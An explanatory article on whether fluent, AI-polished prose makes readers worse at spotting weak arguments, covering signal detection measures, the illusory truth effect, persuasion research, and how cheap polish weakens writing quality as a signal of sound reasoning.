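# How fluent AI-assisted prose affects readers' ability to spot weak arguments

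## What does it mean for good prose to hide a weak argument?

AI-assisted prose is text that a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude, trained on very large amounts of writing) has edited, rewritten or drafted for a person who then presents it to others. These models can write grammatical, confident, well-ordered sentences for almost any position, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Psychologists, argumentation theorists and computer scientists have therefore begun to study how this polish affects readers. It might make them accept more of everything they read, sound or unsound. It might also make them worse at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, which is more worrying. Much of the research is hard to interpret because it does not separate these two effects.

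A small invented case shows the problem. A parent writes to a school board:

> Two schools in are district stopped giving homework last year and the test scores there went up, at both of them. So if all the schools stop homework the scores will go up everywhere.

The parent pastes this into a chatbot, asks for a cleaner version, and sends that instead:

> Last year, two schools in our district stopped assigning homework, and test scores rose at both. If every school does the same, scores will rise throughout the district.

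The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry describes an argument as a set of premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. By that description, the parent's two letters make the same argument. Both have two premises (two schools stopped giving homework; scores rose at both) and one conclusion (scores would rise everywhere if all schools stopped). The parent generalises from only two schools and does not compare them with the schools that kept homework, where scores may have risen just as much. Generalising from too few cases is a fallacy, a recurrent type of faulty reasoning, and it remains after the chatbot fixed the spelling.

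### Fluency, quality and convincingness

Argument quality here means how well the reasons given support the conclusion, whether or not they persuade anyone. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues surveyed theories of argument quality and found broad agreement on three tests. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it. An argument that passes all three is cogent. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) defines sufficient premises as those that give enough support to make drawing the conclusion rational. The homework letter's premises may well be acceptable (the scores did rise) and relevant, but they are not sufficient, and failing one test is enough to make an argument weak.

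Convincingness is how persuasive readers find an argument, sound or not. Wachsmuth and colleagues place persuasive effect under rhetoric, together with clarity, style and arrangement, and keep it apart from logic. They quote an old puzzle of the philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author about what people mean by a "strong" argument: one that wins over its audience, or one "which ought to gain it". Researchers still work with this division. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) scores arguments separately on logic, on rhetoric and on a dialectical dimension, which concerns how far an argument helps to settle a disagreement. (Some theorists reserve "convincing" for arguments that would persuade any reasonable person. Here the word refers only to what actual readers report.)

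Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to take in, which depends on more than the text. Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing several decades of experiments in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, note that a passage may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor, or the arguments are incoherent. People notice the difficulty more readily than its source, so they often blame the wrong thing. A board member who stumbles over "in are district" may feel that something is wrong with the case itself. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) found a rank correlation of .47 between faulty spelling and grammar and the complaint that an argument was unclear and hard to follow. Removing the errors also removes the discomfort, and a good deal of psychology suggests that what reads easily tends to seem truer.

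Readability formulas, which measure things like word and sentence length, only partly capture this experience. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had language models improve student essays and other short argumentative texts. The larger models lowered the texts' reading-ease scores, but two reviewers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the largest model's rewrites 79% of the time. The reviewers agreed with each other on only about two thirds of the texts.

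This leaves open whether polish hides a weak argument or exposes it. Wachsmuth and colleagues treat clarity as a precondition of good logical appeal as well as a matter of style, since vague wording can lead to fallacies. A board member who no longer has to work out what the parent meant can focus more on whether two schools are enough, so polish could expose the flaw. Only experiments can show which happens in practice, and only if they change the prose while keeping the argument the same.

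### What the AI was asked to do

That condition rules out much of what people use AI for. Correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation leaves the argument unchanged almost by definition. Rewriting an argument can also leave it unchanged, if the model keeps the original premises and conclusion, but adding new reasons changes it. If the chatbot had added that heavy homework loads cut into children's sleep, the board would have had another premise to consider, and a member who changed her mind might have done so because of that premise rather than the prose. Experiments in which a model writes a case from nothing therefore measure the effects of style and content together.

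Rewriting is the awkward case because it can easily introduce new material. Huber and Niklaus compared originals and rewritings sentence by sentence. On the longer texts, the largest model they tested, a version of Llama 3.1, mostly merged existing sentences and seldom added or deleted any. It did not appear to check the logic. One student had written that self-driving cars could get confused by GPS trackers and drive down stairs, and the model neither explained nor removed this odd claim. As with the homework letter, the prose improved but the weakness remained. But where a student had cited references, the model sometimes invented more. Across models, very short texts, a category that would include the homework letter, grew by about 40%, apparently because the models added detail.

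A rewrite can also change an argument by making it more modest. If the chatbot had written that scores *might* rise, or that the two schools justify a larger trial, the same premises would have come much closer to supporting the conclusion. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one may be more likely to make this change without being asked. That would help the parent, but the experiment would no longer isolate the effect of prose. To isolate it, researchers have to check that both texts in each pair have the same premises, conclusion and degree of certainty.

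### Measuring whether readers see the flaw

Suppose researchers have a set of such pairs and ask readers to flag every argument they think is flawed. The share of flawed arguments that readers flag is close to useless on its own, because a reader who flags everything scores 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with a memory test, in which someone who answers "yes" to every face from an earlier list may have an excellent memory, or may have no memory of the faces and a habit of saying yes. Researchers can solve this problem by including both flawed and sound arguments and looking at how often readers flag each kind.

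Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for the perception of faint sounds and lights, supplies the measures. It assumes that every argument gives a reader some inner sense that something is wrong, stronger for some arguments than for others. Flawed arguments produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader flags an argument when the sense of wrongness passes a threshold of her own choosing. Let H be the share of flawed arguments that readers flag and F the share of sound arguments that they flag by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard definitions, which come to this:

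d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.524 and z(0.30) is about −0.524. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity: the distance between the average flawed argument and the average sound one in the reader's sense of wrongness. At zero she cannot tell them apart. The measure c is response bias, the position of her threshold relative to the point midway between the two groups. A positive c means that she is slow to flag anything, and in this setting that makes her an accepting reader. (Studies that count answers of "true" or "valid" instead of flags reverse the sign of c, while d′ stays the same.)

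In an invented example, readers of rough prose flag 70% of flawed arguments and 30% of sound ones, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, and c is 0. When the prose is polished, they flag only 55% of the flawed arguments. How to interpret that drop depends on what share of the sound arguments they now flag.

| | Flawed arguments flagged (H) | Sound arguments flagged (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
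| Rough prose | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Polished prose, readers more accepting | 55% | 18% | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| Polished prose, readers less discerning | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 0 |

If readers now flag only 18% of the sound arguments, d′ is 0.126 + 0.915, or 1.04, which is practically unchanged. They can still tell good arguments from bad as well as before, but they are more willing to let arguments pass. If they flag 45% of the sound ones, d′ falls to 0.25, which means they object as often as before but choose what to object to almost at random. A researcher who tested only flawed arguments would see the same 15-point drop in both cases.

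The right remedy depends on whether readers have become more accepting or less discerning. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who tend to catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had stopped seeing the faults. Similarly, telling the more accepting readers to be stricter could bring them back to flagging 70% of flawed arguments and 30% of sound ones. The less discerning readers could get back to flagging 70% of flawed arguments only by also flagging about 61% of sound ones.

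Greater acceptance can make a reader right more often. If four in five of the arguments she reads are sound, the figures for rough prose imply that she judges 70% of them all correctly. The more accepting reader gets about 77% right, because she rejects fewer good arguments, while the less discerning reader gets 55% right. If most arguments are bad, the more accepting reader does worse than she did with rough prose. A single bad argument that leads to a ruinous decision may also outweigh any number of good ones correctly accepted, and d′ and c do not account for this.

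This confusion has already occurred in misinformation research, in the opposite direction. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation by having them use those tricks. Early evaluations found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, and the game became popular because of this. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) recount in *Re-examining the bad news game* that two of them later re-analysed the data with methods that separate sensitivity from bias. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general, including true headlines, and no better at telling true from false.

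Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is free of response bias only if readers' sense of wrongness follows a normal curve for both groups of items, with the same spread. Flawed arguments could easily vary more than sound ones, since some are absurd and others subtly wrong. If readers give graded answers ("certainly flawed", "probably flawed" and so on), researchers can plot H against F at every level of confidence and use the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination and does not assume equal spread. Also, if a reader flags every flawed argument or none of the sound ones, z has no finite value, and researchers have to adjust the count by half an item. Such extreme scores will be common, because arguments take time to read and experiments tend to use few of them.

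### What an experiment needs

The design therefore has four cells: strong and weak arguments, each in rough and polished form. In the homework example, the strong argument might be a letter reporting that the district picked half its schools at random to stop giving homework, and that scores rose more in those schools than in the rest. All four letters would cover the same topic at about the same length. Readers would rate how easy each letter felt to read, to check that the polish made a difference, and how convincing they found it. They would also look for flaws and say what each flaw is. Otherwise, a reader who objected to the spelling in the rough version of the weak letter would count as having caught its bad generalisation.

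Each argument has to appear in both polished and unpolished form, with different readers seeing each, or the polished set may contain flaws that are harder to spot. Seabrooke and colleagues show how much this can matter. An earlier study of the game Bad News, with about a thousand participants in India, had found a clear gain in discrimination, but everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after. When Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants, the gain disappeared.

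It is harder to decide whether each reader should see both rough and polished texts. Schwarz et al. note that fluency has more influence when it varies from one item to the next, because people are more sensitive to changes than to steady states. A mixed set of texts is therefore better for detecting an effect, but it may overstate the effect in an office where every memo has been through the same chatbot. Ideally, researchers would run the experiment both ways.

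Studies that apply signal detection to fluency have so far addressed the question indirectly. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) gave 76 students 64 short logical arguments each, half of them valid. One group read them in a bold, plain typeface, and the other read the same words in a small, pale grey script. An earlier experiment had found that people reasoned more accurately when the typeface was hard to read, but this one found the reverse. Sensitivity to validity was 0.92 with easy type and 0.51 with hard type (on a variant of d′ that allows for unequal spread). Struggling with the letters seems to have left readers less capacity for the logic. Easier reading therefore does not necessarily make people less critical. But the experiment varied typeface rather than prose style, and syllogisms have no room for the smooth transitions and confident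 tone that a chatbot supplies.

Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, tested 1,019 people with more everyday material. Participants first did an easy or a difficult task, such as reading a passage in simple or pedantic words, and then judged whether 20 statements were true. Average d′, a measure of how well they told true statements from false ones, was 0.98 after the easy tasks and 0.99 after the difficult ones. However, only the earlier task varied in difficulty, and everyone judged the same statements. The experiment therefore tests whether the ease of one task affects judgments in the next, not whether a flawed argument is harder to spot when the argument itself is fluent.

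Most experiments on AI writing ask readers how convinced they are, not whether they can spot flaws. These ratings are useful, but they measure what Wachsmuth and colleagues call effectiveness. If polished weak arguments get higher ratings, readers may have missed the flaw, seen it and liked the text anyway, or agreed with the conclusion from the start. Comparing average ratings for strong and weak arguments only partly solves this problem. Seabrooke and colleagues caution that even the difference between the averages mixes discrimination (telling strong arguments from weak ones) with bias (a general tendency to accept or reject arguments). For example, if strong arguments are already rated near the top of the scale, a general increase in acceptance will mostly raise the ratings of weak ones, which narrows the gap and looks like a loss of discernment.

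Ratings can also miss a real loss of judgment. The less discerning readers in the table accept half of all the arguments they see, whether the prose is rough or polished. An experimenter who measured only how often they were convinced would report that polish had no effect, when it had removed most of their ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found a difference between the two measures in real data. People spotted fewer fallacies in arguments that a language model had reframed to carry more emotion, but rated those arguments only slightly more convincing.

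## Why does text that reads easily seem truer?

When people read a sentence, they get its meaning and also a feeling of how easy it was to take in. Common words, short clauses, clear print, rhyme and a familiar subject all make a sentence easier, as does having read it the week before. These sources of ease feel much alike, so readers notice that a sentence was easy to read without noticing what made it easy.

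She then interprets the feeling according to the question she is trying to answer. Fort and Shulman call the rough rules people apply here "naive theories." Things people have met before are usually easy to process, so if the question is whether she has seen a sentence before, ease suggests that she has. Statements that fit what she already knows are easy too, so if the question is whether a sentence is true, ease suggests that it is. If she is judging the writer, ease suggests someone who knows the subject. These rules are often right, but they mislead when the ease comes from something irrelevant to the question, as when a board member reads the chatbot's version of the homework letter easily and takes this as a sign that its argument is coherent.

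Easy text can also change how readers see themselves. In an earlier experiment that Fort and Shulman describe, people who read about science in plain words instead of jargon found the text easier, and those who found it easier were also more likely to see themselves as a "science person". A reader who feels well informed may see less reason to check what she reads, but she may also feel more able to check it. Psychologists still disagree about which tendency is stronger.

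### The illusory truth effect

The oldest evidence comes from repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 statements and asked how confident they were that each was true or false. The statements, on topics including politics, sport and the arts, were all plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. Some statements appeared in all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and others appeared only once. Ratings for the repeated statements rose from session to session, while ratings for the others stayed the same.

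Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. The ratings rose for both true and false statements, so people seem to have become more accepting of all the statements rather than worse at telling true from false.

The largest summary of this research is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), which combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In its main estimate, repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones on average (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

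Ye and colleagues corrected that estimate substantially because small studies in this field tend to report larger effects than big ones, a common pattern when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. They fitted a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision, and used it to predict what a perfectly precise study would find. Without the correction, the estimate is 0.57, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*. The correction is less accurate when results vary widely between studies, as they do here, so the corrected figure is uncertain. Ye and colleagues also had some concerns about possible bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mostly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but those studies did not report reliably different effects from the rest.

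There is little sign that repetition has become less powerful since the previous meta-analysis, by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010). *The truth about the truth* combined 51 studies and measured the effect in two ways. Comparing ratings of the same statement at its first and second appearance gave 0.39, while comparing repeated statements with new ones in the same session gave about 0.5. Ye and colleagues used only the second method, so their estimate should be compared with 0.5. It was slightly higher than that before the correction, which lowered it to 0.37.

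Later studies also support the pattern that Hasher and colleagues found for true and false statements. Across the studies that reported them separately, g was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the two did not differ reliably once Ye and colleagues had allowed for other features of the studies. Research on response times is consistent with this pattern. Researchers can model a true-or-false answer as evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two limits, "true" or "false". Repetition could push readers towards "true", whatever the facts, by starting them closer to that limit or by making evidence for it build up faster. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports signs of both, although the faster build-up appeared only when the analysis included reading time.

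The size of the effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a statement. It was 0.47 when they simply read or listened and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each statement was. When they judged whether the statement was true, it was only 0.10, with an interval that included zero. Ye and colleagues note that the protection from judging truth seems to fade after about two days. The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because the look of a social media post makes people more wary, or because researchers took less care to choose headlines that could plausibly be either true or false.

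The dominant explanation of the effect is fluency. Ye and colleagues also describe a newer one, the referential theory, without taking a side. It holds that a statement seems true when its parts connect coherently with things in the reader's memory, and that encountering the statement once strengthens those connections. The two explanations are compatible, but if the effect comes from ease, anything that makes a text easier to read should also make it seem truer. If it depends on connections left by an earlier reading, polishing a letter the school board has never seen will not reproduce it.

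### Colour, rhyme and long words

Experiments that make a statement easier to read without repeating it are closer to the case of AI-assisted prose. The best known is *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), in which 229 students judged 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in colours that were easy to read, such as dark blue and red, and others in colours that were harder to read, such as yellow and light blue. Students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

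Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes processing feel easier will probably make statements seem truer. But the effect they found was small. *The differential effects of fluency* (2015) puts it at 0.13 standard deviations, about a quarter of the usual figure at the time for repeating a statement. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour may be less robust than researchers had thought.

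This does not prove that visual ease matters less than ease of meaning. A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* for Ye and colleagues' paper points out that nobody has matched colour and repetition for how much ease they produce. A change of colour may make reading only a little easier. Still, the failed replication casts some doubt on the idea that any source of ease makes text seem truer, because the reading times show that the colours did affect processing.

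Rhyme, a feature of style, can make a statement seem truer. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave people unfamiliar aphorisms, either in their original rhyming form or reworded to keep the meaning but lose the rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. The advantage shrank when the researchers told them to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. This instruction apparently let people discount the effect of the rhyme, at least partly.

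Daniel Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) tested how hard-to-read text affects readers' judgments of the writer. In one experiment, he replaced words in application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers judged the writers of the versions with longer words to be less intelligent, whether the original essay was good or bad. A hard-to-read typeface had the same effect. But when the print was obviously poor because the printer was low on toner, readers overcorrected and judged the writer to be more intelligent than they otherwise would have.

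Oppenheimer's readers were judging the writers rather than their claims, and a board member could think well of the parent but still doubt the letter's argument. His results also show that polished text isn't always easy to read. A person who asks a chatbot for a more "professional" version may get longer words and denser sentences, which would make the text harder to take in. Such a version may still impress people for reasons other than fluency, as with the rewritten essays in Huber and Niklaus's study.

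### When ease loses its pull

Most of these experiments mix easy and hard items, or repeated and new ones, and that contrast may exaggerate the effect. The same reviewer in the *Peer Review File* cites earlier work showing that repetition has a stronger effect when people judge repeated and new statements together than when they judge only repeated ones. Ye and colleagues could not confirm this because 361 of their 366 effect sizes came from studies in which each person judged both kinds of statement. The other five averaged 0.17, but their interval, from −0.28 to 0.61, is too wide to show whether the effect is weaker without the contrast.

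If every parent who writes to the board uses a chatbot, no letter stands out for its fluency. The trivia experiments give little idea of how much truer the letters would still seem because they read easily.

People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. After experimenters gave them practice in which the easier statements were mostly false, the usual effect reversed, and easy statements seemed less true. This is good evidence that the link between ease and truth is an interpretation that experience can change. But in two experiments, *The differential effects of fluency* found that people learned the reversal less readily when repetition made the statements easy than when colour did. What they learned from colour also failed to carry over to repetition. Someone who has learned to distrust slick advertisements may therefore still be swayed by a slick policy memo.

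Knowledge offers some protection, though psychologists disagree about how much. Several studies have found that repetition makes people more inclined to accept statements that contradict what they know. To explain this, Fazio and colleagues proposed that people consult their knowledge only when a statement does not feel easy. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) tested that model against one in which people consult their knowledge first, and two experiments with 324 people favoured the knowledge-first model. If that is right, readers rely on ease mainly when they have nothing better to go on, so a school board member who had read the research on homework would be less open to the effect than one who had not.

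### Does ease also weaken scrutiny?

The evidence so far concerns whether readers accept what they read, not whether ease makes them worse at finding flaws. Persuasion researchers typically approach the second question with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the early 1980s. In this model, "elaboration" means thinking about the merits of an argument. People elaborate when they have both the motivation and the ability. Otherwise they rely more on cues that take little thought, such as the speaker's reputation.

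The typical experiment varies both the strength of the arguments and the reader's motivation. In one of the best known, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students about a proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard that it might start the next year, which would affect them, and others that it might start in ten years. Within each group, some received strong arguments and others weak ones. The strength of the arguments made a large difference to the opinions of students whom the exam would affect. For the rest, it mattered less, and the expertise of the source mattered more.

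The gap between readers' reactions to strong and weak arguments thus measures how carefully they scrutinise them, and it should narrow if fluent prose makes readers less careful. But Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by asking other people what thoughts the arguments prompted, and counted an argument as strong if those thoughts were mostly favourable. "Strong" in these experiments therefore means convincing to people who think about the argument, and such arguments are usually, but not always, well reasoned.

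Under the model, the effect of polish can depend on the reader's motivation. A board member who cares little about homework may treat smooth prose, like a source's expertise, as a reason to agree without much thought. For a motivated member, clearer prose may make the flaw easier to see. Petty and others have also proposed the self-validation hypothesis, that easy processing makes people more confident in whatever they are already thinking. A reader who is thinking "but that's only two schools" would then be surer of her objection because the letter was easy to read. Ease would widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments for careful readers and narrow it for careless ones.

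Syllogisms allow a stricter test, because logic settles which arguments are valid. They also show how far people's opinions of a conclusion interfere with their judgment of the reasoning. Consider two invented examples:

> All birds need water. Robins need water. So robins are birds.

> Everything that flies is a bird. Bats fly. So bats are birds.

The conclusion about robins is true but does not follow from the premises, since daffodils need water too, while the conclusion about bats is false but follows. People tend to accept arguments like the first and reject arguments like the second. This is called belief bias.

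Trippas and colleagues also measured belief bias in their experiment comparing easy and hard typefaces. On their scale of response bias, where lower numbers mean a greater readiness to answer "valid", people averaged −0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.14 for unbelievable ones. Part of the belief bias was therefore a greater willingness to accept believable conclusions. People were also slightly worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable (a sensitivity of 0.57, against 0.76), which suggests that they examined conclusions more closely when they doubted them.

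The typeface did not change how much an argument's believability affected people's readiness to accept it. But among students who scored above the middle on a short reasoning test, those who read easy type judged unbelievable arguments more accurately than believable ones, with sensitivity scores of 1.48 and 1.00. With hard type, the scores were 0.76 and 0.74, so the extra care these students gave to doubtful conclusions had disappeared. Trippas and colleagues suggest that struggling with the print used up the mental resources this care required. The groups had fewer than 20 people each, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if easy reading made people less critical.

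### The dispute over hard-to-read type

Much of the support for the idea that easy reading makes people less alert comes from an experiment by Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007). They used short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the reader has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Alter and colleagues found that people solved more of these problems when the print was hard to read. They proposed that difficulty makes readers sense that something is wrong, slow down, and catch the mistake. Fort and Shulman describe a related result in which people were asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People were more likely to notice that it should be Noah when the question was in a hard-to-read typeface.

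The reasoning benefit of hard-to-read type has not replicated well. Trippas and colleagues report that Thompson and colleagues (2013) found no effect, and their own experiment found that hard-to-read type made reasoning worse. They note that both earlier teams counted correct answers without separating sensitivity from response bias, which may explain some of the disagreement. Stronger evidence against the benefit comes from *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015), which pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts and found that, overall, people took slightly longer over hard-to-read problems but solved no more of them.

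If difficult text reliably made readers check arguments more carefully, polishing it would remove that prompt and make them more likely to miss flaws. The replications remove most of the support for this explanation. They do not rule out others, because a hard-to-read typeface makes words difficult to see without changing how an argument unfolds.

Fort and Shulman's own experiment is the most direct test of fluency with signal detection measures. Participants did an easy or difficult task before judging a set of true and false statements. The two groups did not differ in sensitivity or response bias. The average bias score was −0.26 after the easy tasks and −0.29 after the difficult ones, with negative scores meaning a tendency to answer "true". For some participants, the task was to read an article written either at about the level of a 14-year-old or at that of a university student. Their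 sensitivity was 1.01 after the easier version and 1.02 after the harder one.

Fort and Shulman nevertheless conclude that ease can make people more discerning, based on a chain of associations. Easy tasks felt easier, people who found the task easier felt more able to understand current affairs, and people who felt more able were better at telling true from false. The chain is statistically reliable but tiny, adding between 0.01 and 0.02 to d′. Participants also rated their own understanding after they had judged the statements, so doing well may have made them feel capable, as Fort and Shulman acknowledge. The people who did the easy tasks rated their understanding slightly lower on average than the others did (4.73 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale), so something else must have counteracted any boost from ease.

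### From trivia to whole arguments

Almost all the evidence on how ease of reading affects whether text seems true comes from single sentences. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) reviewed 181 studies and found that most had repeated trivia statements word for word within a single session. Trivia statements are good for detecting a small effect because each person can judge dozens of them in a few minutes. Researchers also choose statements that people are unlikely to know, so participants have little to go on except how the statement feels.

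The effect could be weaker or stronger for arguments than for trivia statements. It could be weaker because an argument contains reasons, which readers can judge as well as how easily the text reads. An argument also takes longer to read, so the ease of one sentence may wear off before the reader reaches the conclusion. The effect could be stronger because much of the ease of a good paragraph comes from how its sentences connect. A chatbot can put "therefore" between two barely related sentences, and a reader who follows the link without effort may feel that she has followed an inference. Experiments that vary colour contrast or rhyme don't test this possibility.

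Repetition can also make a claim seem truer, and a well-organised memo often states its recommendation at both the beginning and the end. Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases produced this illusory truth effect as well as exact repetition did, although only 16 of their effect sizes involved paraphrase. A chatbot that adds an introduction and a conclusion to someone's draft might therefore make the main claim more believable through repetition, apart from any improvement in the sentences. Readers are unlikely to think of a memo's summary as a second exposure to its claim.

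The most important difference is that readers can find the flaw in the homework letter from the text alone. A board member who knows nothing about the district can spot it by asking whether two schools are enough. A person who doubts that Osorno is in Chile has to know some geography or look it up, and reading the sentence more carefully will not help.

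## When is good writing a fair sign of good thinking?

A school board member with forty letters to read before a meeting cannot check the reasoning in each one closely. If the better-written letters also tend to be better reasoned, she can save time by giving more credit to letters that read easily, and she will be right more often than if she guessed. This shortcut is more reliable when that tendency is stronger in the letters she gets.

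### The argument for trusting ease

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argued that people are usually justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth. They used the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard, that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that reliably produces true beliefs. They counted a process as reliable if it does better than chance, which for a true-or-false question means being right more than half the time.

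Their argument concerns statements that have become easy to process because a person has met them before. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that such a statement is true:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Here P(fluent | true) is the share of true statements that feel fluent, and P(true) is the share of statements the person has met that are true. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The two fluency terms then cancel, so the probability that a fluent statement is true equals P(true). If a person has met more true statements than false ones, a fluent statement is more likely true than not.

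Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most statements people come across are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. Researchers who checked cancer information on Wikipedia found that less than 2% of it was inaccurate. Reber and Unkelbach accept that advertising and political campaigns are exceptions, because people may repeat false claims on purpose in them.

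On these assumptions, people trust fluency too little. In an earlier experiment, participants judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of such statements were true, people who answered this way would be right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while people who accepted every repeated statement would be right 90% of the time.

But the simplified formula assumes that true and false statements are equally fluent, which removes fluency from the formula. Under that assumption, fluency can't help anyone tell true statements from false ones, and a fluent statement is likely to be true only because most statements are. Reber and Unkelbach note that false statements may be less fluent, because they fit less well with what people already know. That would make fluency a better cue than their formula implies, but they knew of no evidence that false statements are less fluent.

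They report one reviewer's alternative calculation in a footnote. It covers all possible statements, not just those a person has come across, and assumes that only one in a thousand is true. It also assumes that a third of true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand false ones. A fluent statement then has about a one in four chance of being true. This fails the better-than-chance test, even though fluency has made the statement about 250 times more likely to be true. "Better than chance" is therefore a poor measure of how informative a cue is. The board member needs to know how far a letter's polish should change her mind, which depends on how much more common polish is among sound arguments than among weak ones.

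The reasons for thinking most statements are true also apply less well to her letters. People who write to a school board want something from it, so their letters are more like campaign material than an encyclopedia.

### When everyone can polish

Suppose that half of the letters to the board make sound arguments. Before chatbots, 80% of the sound letters were polished, and 30% of the weak ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 weak letters, 110 would be polished, and 80 of those would be sound, so a polished letter was sound with a probability of 0.73. Now suppose that AI raises the shares to 95% and 90%. Of the 185 polished letters, 95 are sound, and the probability falls to 0.51. (All these figures are invented.)

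| | Sound letters polished | Weak letters polished | Chance that a polished letter is sound | Chance that a rough letter is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 30% | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| With AI | 95% | 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The ratio of the two shares measures how informative polish is. Before AI, polish was 2.7 times as common among sound letters as among weak ones. With AI, it is only 1.06 times as common, so readers can learn almost nothing from it, whatever proportion of the letters is sound. If four in five were sound, for example, a polished letter would have a 0.81 probability of being sound, compared with 0.80 for a letter picked at random. Trusting polished letters would then easily pass Reber and Unkelbach's test, but only because most letters were sound anyway.

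A reader can become both more accepting and less discerning without changing her habits. For example, a hypothetical board member might accept every polished letter and reject every rough one. Before AI, she rejects 70% of weak letters and 20% of sound ones, and judges 75% of letters correctly. With AI, she rejects 10% of weak letters and 5% of sound ones, and judges about 53% correctly. Her sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.37 to 0.36, and her response bias (c) rises from 0.16 to 1.46.

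An experiment that presents each argument in both rough and polished form cannot detect this kind of loss. It makes polish equally common among strong and weak arguments, so a reader who relies on polish will seem to judge poorly, even if doing so has served her well elsewhere. Reber and Unkelbach make a similar complaint about research on repetition. They say psychologists have often treated relying on fluency as an error because their experiments deliberately break any link between familiarity and truth.

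### Why a cue has to cost something

Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on education as a signal to employers gave economists a theory of when people can trust a cue that others have a motive to fake. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this theory to job applications. In its model, any worker could improve her chances by putting more effort into an application, but able workers find the effort easier, so they put in more. Employers can therefore learn something about a worker's ability from her application, even if nothing in the text demonstrates that ability.

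The same reasoning applies to the letters. Suppose a parent would spend up to ten hours on a letter to have the board take her seriously. A parent who has thought her argument through can write a clear letter in four hours. One whose thinking is muddled would need fifteen, because she would have to sort out the argument first or find a way to write around its gaps. Only the first parent will write a clear letter, so the board can take its clarity as a sign that she has thought her argument through. If a chatbot lets both parents produce a clear letter in five minutes, both will, and the board can no longer use clarity to tell which of them has done that thinking.

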